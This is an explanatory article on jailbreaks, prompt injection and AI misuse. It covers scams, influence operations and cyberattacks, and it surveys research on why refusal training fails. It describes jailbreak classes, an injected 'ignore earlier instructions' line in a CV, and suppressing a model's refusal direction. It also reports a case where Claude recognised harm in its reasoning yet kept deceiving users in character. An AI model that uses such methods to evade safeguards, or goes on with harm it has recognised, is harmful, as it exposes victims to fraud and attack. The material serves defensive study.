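# Manipulating generative AI into producing illegal or harmful content, and the filters that try to prevent it

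## What does it mean to manipulate a generative model into harmful output?

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request, usually written in ordinary language. The companies that build them forbid some outputs, including weapons instructions, attack code, scripts for fraud and sexual images of children. To enforce these bans, they add safeguards, which are measures inside or around the model to stop it from producing or delivering harmful output. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards and yields output the developer meant to block. According to GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing by the audit office of the US Congress, no generative AI system in use at the end of 2025 was immune to such misuse.

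### How a request becomes an output

A text generator, or large language model, works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, selects one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The user's request is part of the text that the model continues. In most products, the company puts a system prompt before the request to describe the task and set some rules.

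Many image generators start from random noise. During training, engineers add noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. In use, the model removes noise in many small steps, each guided by the words of the request, until a picture that fits them remains.

A generative model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, whenever its predictions are wrong. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers usually start by gathering an immense number of examples from across the internet and spending weeks or months training a "base model" on them, a stage known as pre-training. The web contains chemistry textbooks and descriptions of software flaws, as well as scam letters, extremist tracts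 and pornography. A base model that predicts all of this well can also produce more of it.

Deleting the worst documents helps only in part. A model may still arrive at a dangerous ability by connecting individually harmless pieces of knowledge, as noted in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers.

So developers train the base model further, including refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Developers supply examples of bad requests paired with suitable refusals, then have people or other models rate competing answers, and adjust the weights to favour the answers with better ratings. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell these models, concedes that current methods change surface behaviour but leave the underlying capabilities alone. The model can still produce the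 forbidden answer after refusal training, and a jailbreak is an attempt to make it do so.

### What counts as harmful output

Some material is illegal to make or hold, with very narrow exceptions. The clearest case is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which here includes material generated by AI. Most countries criminalize producing and possessing it, though their laws differ on wholly synthetic images. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and the company reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States. In one respect, this is the easiest category to design safeguards for, because no ordinary user has a legitimate reason to ask for CSAM and the system therefore doesn't need to work out who is asking.

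Providers also forbid a great deal of lawful material. Someone who writes five thousand emails urging people to vote for a candidate breaks no law in most democracies, provided the emails follow the rules on spam and election spending. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page, users may not generate campaign messages at scale, even if a human checks every message before it goes out, but they may get help with a speech that a person will deliver. The words could be identical in both cases, but OpenAI objects to the scale and the automation because, it says, the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. Another provider could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, and a user who jailbreaks a model to get the emails has broken the terms of service but perhaps no law.

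Dual-use material is knowledge or tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccine development but could also help someone make a dangerous pathogen worse. A virologist and someone who intends harm might type the same question, and the model usually has little except the words to go on. Blocking the virologist would be a false positive, which is when a safeguard blocks a harmless request or response. If the safeguard lets the harmful request through, the damage depends on the uplift, which is how far the model's help takes someone beyond what other available tools already allow. Textbook material gives almost no uplift, but patient help with a laboratory step that keeps failing might give a good deal.

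One option is to check who is asking. The Frontier Model Forum describes arrangements in which a developer gives verified medical researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. Checking a person's credentials is often easier than judging a request by its wording, but it excludes anyone without an institution to support them.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and plain malfunction

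In a jailbreak the attacker is the user. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, places jailbreaks in its taxonomy among "direct prompting attacks", in which the person interacting with the system is also the person attacking it, and gives their purpose as getting round restrictions on the model's output. Many jailbreaks obtain a single answer and fail on the next question. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons, so one discovery can serve many questions and many people. (NIST uses "universal" more loosely, for any attack that works across a range of separate queries.)

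Prompt injection has a different victim. In its indirect form, which is the relevant one here, a third party hides instructions in material that the model will process for someone else. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides text in a CV, telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter has done nothing wrong and wants the safeguards to work.

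The attack is possible because a language model has no separate channel for instructions. A well-built database query keeps commands separate from data, but the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore thinks engineers may never fully fix this. The resulting advice is to limit the damage by giving a system that is processing a stranger's email no more privileges than the stranger would have. That is sensible for a recruiter or an office assistant, but it does nothing about a user who wants the model to write something forbidden, because the harm is then in the text itself.

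Writers often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The programmer Willison (2024) complained that people use the first term when they mean the second, and in *Adversarial Machine Learning* he faulted an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy for classifying jailbreaks as prompt injection. The confusion affects how one should read the attack success rate, the usual measure, which is the share of test attempts that obtain the harmful output. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the previous year's International AI Safety Report, put the rate at about half when attackers get ten tries. But they define "prompt injection" broadly, as inputs designed to circumvent safeguards, so their figure is a poor estimate of how often a user can extract weapons advice, for example. The rate also depends on the number of tries. If tries were independent, a 7 per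 cent chance of success on each would be enough to produce a rate of about half over ten, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ is roughly 0.52. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the tries are not independent, and a rate for one attempt cannot be compared with a rate for ten without more information.

Models sometimes produce harmful output without being attacked. The International AI Safety Report treats fabricated facts, flawed code and misleading advice as malfunctions, separately from malicious use, and GAO mentions chatbots that fail to discourage a user's interest in self-harm. The Frontier Model Forum adds misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The same filter may well catch a dangerous answer whatever its cause. Attacks require different testing, however, because an attacker can study the filter and return with a better attempt. Developers therefore rely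 on red teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system's safeguards in order to find and fix weaknesses. Authorisation matters because OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing as well as the circumvention of safeguards.

### Following one request

Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot for a set of messages that pose as a bank and ask customers to confirm their passwords.

Developers can first try to prevent this when they choose the training data, by leaving out documents that would teach a dangerous skill. This is close to useless against a request for a fake letter from a bank, because any model that can write an ordinary bank letter can also write a convincing fake. Bengio and colleagues report some evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as help with weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Even for complex abilities, the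 Frontier Model Forum warns that removing all dual-use material would badly damage a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.

The next safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline plainly worded requests for such content. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which describes how the company protects its own model, lists attempts to create fraudulent content among the things Claude learns to recognise. The fraudster can reword the request, and the International AI Safety Report finds that this still sometimes works. Refusal training can also produce false positives, since a bank's security team may want these same messages to train its staff.

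Classifiers, also called content filters, are automated systems separate from the model that check a request, a response or both and determine whether to block them. A classifier may be another language model or a linear probe, which is a small classifier that needs little computing power and uses the first model's internal activity instead of its text. An input filter checks the fraudster's request. The conversation can continue after a filter flags something. For example, when Anthropic's classifiers detect that a user may be seeking spam or malware, the company can add instructions to the system prompt that steer the answer away from harm.

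An output filter examines what the model has written. In some systems it does this while the answer is still appearing, so that it can cut the answer off partway. It has an advantage over an input filter because a fraudster can hide the purpose of a request, but the finished message has to be usable for fraud and so often looks fraudulent. But a well-made fake asking a bank's customers to log in may differ from a real letter only in the web address.

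Account monitoring uses evidence that no single message contains. One letter from a bank is ambiguous, but its purpose becomes clear when the same account produces four hundred variants for six banks in an afternoon. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, analyses the summaries for such patterns, and can warn the user or close the account. Monitoring is slower than a filter, so some messages may go out before anyone acts. It also requires the company to keep and examine records of what people typed, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges reduces privacy.

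Once the fraudster has copied the messages out, the model's provider can no longer control them, and stopping them falls to the services that carry them, such as mail services, social networks and web hosts. Attackers also target these services' filters. NIST describes how attackers sent Google's Gmail millions of emails to try to corrupt its spam filter, so that later malicious mail would pass. AI developers can help a little by watermarking output with a faint pattern that marks it as machine-made. But it hardly matters whether a machine wrote a scam, and Bengio and colleagues found that fairly simple processing can remove or forge such marks.

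Not every harmful request passes through all six points. Someone who obtains weapons advice doesn't need to post it, so the last check never applies. With CSAM, the offence is complete once the image exists, so a platform that removes it later can limit the harm but not prevent it.

### What a download removes

All of this assumes that the model runs on its provider's computers. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a fraudster who uses one faces fewer obstacles.

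| Point of intervention | After the model is downloaded |
|---|---|
| Training data | Still effective, because the choice of data shaped the weights; a user can train missing knowledge back in |
| Refusal training | Comes with the download; a user can remove it with further training |
| Input filter | Gone, unless the new operator installs one |
| Output filter | Gone, unless the new operator installs one |
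| Account monitoring | Gone, because the developer sees no account and no conversations |
| Platform where the result appears | Unchanged |

A business that builds a customer-service assistant on a downloaded model has good reason to add its own filters, but a fraudster does not. The developer also cannot correct a mistake after release the way the operator of a hosted service can. The International AI Safety Report notes that nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, and that a repaired version protects only those who choose to install it.

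## Who misuses generative models, and how much effort does it take?

Much of the public evidence on misuse comes from AI companies, which search their own accounts for abuse and publish some of what they find. They cannot see how people use downloaded models, and the cases they publish are not a random sample. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones. Reports like this are good evidence of what people have managed to do with a chatbot, but not of how often they do it.

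### Scammers

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fictitious dating service. The advertisements led to a chatbot, also running on OpenAI's models, that played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing the men to pay for increasingly expensive "missions". The model also translated between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, and compiled daily reports of how much the gang hoped to take from each victim. Some users were open about their work, including one who gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice.

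The gang supplied the staff, the fake dating sites, the payment channels and the money for advertising. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements did much to attract victims. Its evidence on the scale of the fraud comes mostly from what the scammers typed. This suggests that they had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

A second group, also probably in Cambodia, posed as law firms that could recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. It used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from its targets, sometimes asking it to write like a lawyer. The group also got ChatGPT to produce a forged membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Requests to translate letters are almost always innocent, but the safeguards had a fair chance of catching the request for the card, since few people have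 a good reason to want one.

A third Cambodian network, in the border town of Poipet, ran romance, fake investment and fake police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, lists much the same uses of the model: inventing identities, translating, writing promotional material and drafting notices to staff. The first lead came from WhatsApp, not from OpenAI's own monitoring.

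A fraud that Anthropic found in April 2026 relied far more on the model. A Chinese app studio had built more than 20 dating apps, filled them with invented people, and used Claude to write their messages. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 of these personas chatted with at least 25,000 users, who believed they were talking to humans and paid to continue. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages in that time, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person typing one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 typists to match that output. The studio also hired people, roughly one for every three personas, for video calls and other tasks Claude could not do.

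None of this required a clever jailbreak. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but it still answered in character. Some of these exchanges were with users who had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. A fraudster who splits the work into ordinary-looking tasks may never trigger a refusal.

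### Covert influence operations

Covert influence operations try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. Generating their posts with a model takes little effort, but someone still has to get people to read them. In one of OpenAI's February cases, a user connected with Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account, with views ranging from 57 to over 150,000.

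OpenAI attributes the gap in views mainly to the accounts, since the first had more than 600,000 followers and the second had 827. That explanation roughly fits the 700-fold difference in followers and 2,600-fold difference in views. The model generated all six posts, so the comparison cannot show whether a human writer would have done better or worse.

Another user, probably in Russia, used ChatGPT to write long articles on African politics. The articles were plausible, but someone still had to get editors to accept them. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline and no credible evidence that Godsin exists. The operation's Facebook pages did badly, and the largest had about 3,000 followers. The Breakout Scale rates how far an operation spreads, from 1 to 6. OpenAI put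 this one at the low end of Category 4 because mainstream sites had published its work.

The February report also describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. The user's documents described a wider programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen. The refusal kept OpenAI's product out of the planning, but it does not seem to have delayed the campaign much. The part of the campaign that OpenAI could find drew little attention, and its YouTube videos had single-digit views.

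Later cases involve more elaborate fronts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), from August, describes a supposed expert institute in Israel whose website carried copied and misattributed academic work. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names, and OpenAI put the Russian one in Category 5, the first operation it has disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

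Bot Mutiny reports that the Russians behind the highest-rated operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. They also used it to produce fake leaked documents (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). But much of the research published by the operation's front organisation was done by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

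### Cybercriminals and spies

The evidence that AI has changed what attackers can do is stronger for computer crime. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 per cent, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network they had already entered, which is harder because the attacker must react to an unfamiliar system.

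Each account received a risk score out of 100, the sum of marks for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score, at 0.28, so it accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

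Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work without having to become more skilled. They may be right, but they also accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The score rests on Anthropic's own judgements, and the study includes only accounts whose activity the company could describe in enough detail. The score also does not measure uplift directly, because nobody observed the same attackers working without Claude.

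Anthropic's September report describes some of the riskier uses. One espionage group, which the company connects with the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, altered it until it went undetected. This automation takes away much of the time defenders used to gain when they learned to recognise an attacker's tools. The group was clearly capable before it had Claude, so in this case AI made experts faster.

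Anthropic suspects some criminals of having ties to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands payment not to leak it. In one theft, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft, which reached the data of roughly 200 client organisations, AI agents did nearly all the work. The criminals often didn't understand the systems they were robbing and left the details to the model. They still had to find a way in, usually with stolen credentials, and turn the data into money.

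A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist ran the month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from other customers. Stolen keys are attractive because the owner pays the bill and the activity appears under the owner's name, which also makes account monitoring harder.

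Anthropic concludes from such cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." The cases it describes support a slightly narrower claim. For example, two of the operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. AI let a small team with some training do what would once have taken a larger one, which is worrying but doesn't show that a beginner could do the same.

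### People planning violence

Authorities say gunmen have used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, ABC News reports in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). It also reports that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Anthropic's model.

What the gunmen asked for matters a great deal, because an attacker who "used AI" may have looked up a building's opening hours or had a chatbot find and fix the flaw in a plan. Telling these apart requires the conversation itself and some knowledge of what the attacker had already worked out. Even then, it is hard to say what the person would have done with a search engine instead.

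### Investigators posing as users

Investigators can pose as attackers instead of waiting for real cases. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN posed as teenagers and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks. Eight chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. The other two helped in half or fewer, so the result depended on the product.

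However, a count of responses doesn't show whether the answers would add up to a workable plan, or whether they went beyond what a teenager could find online. A simulated teenager also follows a script, while a real one might give up after the first refusal or keep trying for weeks.

GAO, the congressional audit office, tried to find out whether the platforms' answers would work. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated October and released to the public in November, its investigators covertly tested the four most used platforms, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Experts helped them choose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario.

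All four platforms eventually produced information that could help someone carry out an attack, including a method and specific targets, each in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded every time by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They checked the results through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including one who, according to ABC News, commanded a fire department's bomb squad.

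Investigators ran the test once per platform and did not reveal which platform gave which result, so it cannot be used to rank the platforms. Four successes out of four also do not show that attempts almost always succeed. If each attempt had only a 47 per cent chance of succeeding, all four would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Each attempt could also have involved hours of persistent prompting rather than a single request.

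No platform faced both scenarios, and GAO validated only the parts of the plans it could check safely. The companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests in the spring. Still, the tests showed that a determined user could get past the safeguards of every leading platform within a day, without rare expertise in jailbreaking.

### Faster experts or more capable novices?

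On one reading of this record, models mostly speed up what people could already do. Romance scams are far older than chatbots, and Russia was placing articles under false names long before ChatGPT. Even the attack plans fit this reading. According to the public summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information was not new, and the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

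The same finding can also support the other interpretation, that models lower the bar for novices. Weeks of tedious research are a barrier, because someone who starts planning an attack in anger may lose interest or confide in a friend before finishing. A model that does the research in an afternoon adds no new knowledge, but it may increase the number of people who can use what is already known. So the two interpretations conflict less than they seem to, at least where the obstacle is patience. A good written plan helps less where the obstacle is manual skill, as in much laboratory work.

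The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers would give two similar groups of novices the same task, one with a model and internet access and the other with internet access only. The difference in their results would be the uplift. GAO had no group working without AI, so its "weeks or months" is only an estimate. Anthropic judges uplift after the fact, by how much speed, scale and depth a model seems to have added to an operation. This is sensible for investigators who have only logs, but it depends on their guess about what the attacker would have managed alone.

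In biology, where the worst outcomes are possible, Anthropic describes the evidence from controlled tests as ambiguous. Its observations of actual use are also inconclusive. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity from what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential, and Claude's help ranged from organising documents to substantively speeding up the research. Anthropic does not take this as evidence that Claude is about to enable a biological attack.

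The people in these cases were trained researchers. In two cases they were redesigning toxins for stated medical purposes, and Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through. The company had designed the classifier to stop novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential, not to stop specialists from studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic now argues that it can safely offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users it has vetted.

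All of this evidence also lags behind the technology. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report, which concerned copying a model's abilities, involved its Fable or Mythos models. The attackers in the other cases used less capable models. Even an accurate account of how much last year's models helped attackers could therefore understate how much this year's would help them if the safeguards failed.

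## Why can a model that was trained to refuse be talked into complying?

The most widely used explanation has two parts. First, a model is trained to be both helpful and safe, and a request can make these aims conflict. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave this explanation in *Jailbroken*, when they could test the leading chatbots only from the outside. Researchers working with open-weight models have since looked for the causes inside the model.

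### Two gaps in the training

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, to follow instructions and to decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, and Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where they aren't. An attacker can phrase a request so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction or would be a very unlikely way to continue the text. The model has been trained to avoid both, and it complies if that training outweighs its safety training. Some of the conflict is deliberate, because the training method behind GPT-4 also penalises a model for drifting too far from its base model. Safety training therefore always involves a compromise.

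The second cause, "mismatched generalisation", arises because a base model learns from an enormous variety of text, while the examples used to teach refusal are far fewer and probably include few requests in unusual forms. The model may therefore understand and answer a request written in such a form, although it would refuse the plain version.

Wei and colleagues tried 28 manipulations, built mostly on these two ideas, against GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests from the companies' own red teaming. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 and Claude none. For every request, at least one manipulation worked on each model. On a further 317 requests, the three best manipulations together succeeded on 96 per cent for GPT-4 and 99 per cent for Claude.

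Those models are long out of date, so the percentages matter less now than the control tests. One manipulation worked on a quarter of the requests to GPT-4, but on none when the researchers reversed its instructions. This suggests that the model complied because of the conflict itself, not just the odd wording.

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attempt in the study failed. But Claude also refused a harmless request in the same framing, and other manipulations still worked. GPT-4's greater capability made it vulnerable to one kind of disguised request, which it could read and sometimes answered, while the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand it.

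Wei and colleagues could not inspect the models or their training data, so their account remained a hypothesis. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and tried to refine it by examining which domains of language each training stage covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for the second cause from tests that combined several manipulations.

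### The opening words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. For two small models, Llama 2 and Gemma, they compared the probabilities that the chat and base versions gave to the next token at each position in a harmful answer. The difference was large at the start and much smaller afterwards.

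The chat models began about 96 per cent of their answers to harmful requests with a stock apology or statement of inability. This opening itself prevented most of the harmful answers. When the researchers supplied a suitable refusal opening to base models, which had no refusal training, the share of harmful answers fell from 69 per cent to 2 per cent for Llama 2 and from 85 per cent to 1 per cent for Gemma.

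A little arithmetic shows why this looks safe in ordinary testing. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability that the rest follows from that opening:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(rest, given that opening)

Suppose refusal training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The model now gives a harmful answer in 0.09% of attempts, down from 45%. But if anything gets the model past the opening, the chance of a harmful answer is still 0.9.

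This explains several weaknesses that had seemed unrelated. Some attacks influence how the answer begins, and some automated searches look for input that makes an agreeable opening more likely. Repeated sampling can produce a different opening by chance. The same fact also helps explain why a little retraining can undo refusals, a problem mostly for open-weight models.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data cause the problem. People who write example answers for training don't write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Later in training, the model's own answers to harmful requests nearly always open with a refusal, so training rarely penalises the harmful text that could follow a different opening.

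Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Once an answer has begun as a refusal, even a base model tends to continue it as one, so it learns little from the later words of a sample refusal. Their proof assumes that the model becomes almost certain of each next token after the opening. In the two Llama models they measured, the average probability of the next token rose sharply but only to around a half, which supports a weaker version of the argument. They also report that harmful text introduced later can redirect an answer even after a long stretch of refusal, so protecting the opening is not enough.

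### A signal for refusal

For every token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that each layer updates. A "direction" is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared these numbers on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models, and found one direction in each model that controlled refusal. Suppressing it made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, including a request for the health benefits of yoga, which one model declined because yoga could be dangerous.

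The finding helps explain how a model can stop refusing but keep its other abilities. If refusal depends on a narrow signal, an input only has to weaken that signal. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) measured a marked drop in the signal when models processed jailbreak prompts.

Later work corrected the claim that only one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found families of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found that each set had its own direction. The similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

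Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal. So Arditi and colleagues were roughly right about how easy refusal is to control, but their account of the mechanism behind it was too simple.

According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model has separate internal signals for harm and refusal, and that the harm signal can persist when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to compare three kinds of manipulation. One, an invented persona, left the harm signal intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Another, disguising the request as computer code, suppressed both, so that internally the request resembled a harmless one.

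These two results match the 2023 account well. With the persona, the model's activity marked the request as harmful but the model answered anyway, as competing objectives would predict. The disguised request never registered as harmful, as expected if safety training had not covered that form. The third manipulation, rewording, fits the account less well. It lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still complied. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) had already found that a drop in the harm signal was not clearly related to how often a jailbreak worked.

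Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing the harmful answer, even if it had been absent when the model processed the request. By then the model had already started answering, and it usually finished. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal becomes clearer as the harmful text grows longer, which makes it possible to check an answer partway through and stop it.

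### Classes of manipulation

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) sorts jailbreaks into seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation (a false claim to special authority), cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning (here, corrupting the conversation, not the training data). The families overlap, and many attempts combine several. Five broader classes are enough for choosing a defence.

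| Class | Families it draws on | Weakness it exploits | Kind of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False context or role | Impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, goal conflict | Pressure to help and to follow instructions outweighs safety training | Judge what the answer would enable, whatever purpose the user states |
| Disguised form | Obfuscation | Refusal training does not cover the form of the request | Broader training, and filters that understand everything the model understands |
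| Gradual escalation | Data poisoning | Each message looks like a small step from the one before | Assess the whole conversation |
| Splitting a task | Part of cognitive overload | No single part reveals the purpose | Compare requests across a conversation or an account |
| Automated search | A separate category in the taxonomy | Small changes to the input can weaken a narrow refusal signal | Train against such searches, and detect and limit repeated attempts |

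To test the taxonomy, the researchers had 48 master's students attack a small Italian and English model. The students succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, or about 14 per cent. Plain requests worked 6 per cent of the time. Success rates for the seven families of attack ranged from 9 per cent for obfuscation to 17 per cent for data poisoning. Ready-made strings from earlier automated searches worked 24 per cent of the time.

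This order may not hold for other models. Some of the tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a hidden word, had nothing to do with dangerous material. A small model may also resist disguised requests because it can't read them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in 2023.

Gradual escalation and task splitting are difficult for refusal training to handle because the evidence is spread out. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences, distinguishes systems that examine single tokens, whole messages or entire conversations, and only the last kind is well placed to detect a slow escalation. Even then, detection is imperfect. When Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the users' messages from 91 successful attacks, it identified 66 per cent as jailbreak attempts, and 78 per cent when they also gave it the taxonomy.

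*ShallowDefend* (2026) counters escalation by training the model itself to assess the conversation before answering. This spreads the effect of safety training across the assessment, so the defence no longer depends on the response opening with an apology. Such an assessment cannot help when a user splits a task across several accounts, or when each conversation looks ordinary by itself, as with the Chinese studio's dating apps.

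### Training on the failures

Adversarial training shows a model situations where it fails and teaches it the right response. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 artificial examples in which the answer starts out harmful and then switches to a refusal. They trained Llama 2 further on these examples, along with ordinary requests so that it would stay useful.

Before the training, the model continued between 42 and 57 per cent of the harmful answers that the researchers began for it. Afterwards it continued 3 to 5 per cent. The training also helped against an automated search, an attack it had not directly covered, but much less. The search's success rate on the same set of harmful requests fell from 37 to 18 per cent. The model's general quality declined slightly, as it won 49.5 per cent of comparisons with a reference model, down from 51.8 per cent.

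Newer training methods suppress unsafe text further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, across three models, suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly in total as a standard method. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the standard method's effect had largely faded, staged training raised the average suppression from 3.3 to 9.0.

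Chua and colleagues instead train the harm and refusal signals to rise together, both when the model processes a request and when it writes the answer. This cut the average success rate across four kinds of attack by a factor of about 4.7 in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than before. The tests covered attackers who can only send prompts, not those who can alter the model.

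### Reasoning about the rules

OpenAI took another approach, which it calls deliberative alignment, with its o1 and o3 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. OpenAI gives a model a request together with the relevant safety policy and records its reasoning and answer. A second model removes the unsafe examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the request and trains the model to produce the same reasoning without it. A further stage rewards good answers.

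In principle, this addresses both of the causes that Wei and colleagues identified. A rule can apply to forms of request that were absent from the training examples, and the model can weigh a user's claims against the policy. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that a related method changes the model's responses to safety questions throughout the reasoning and the answer, but has little effect on general questions.

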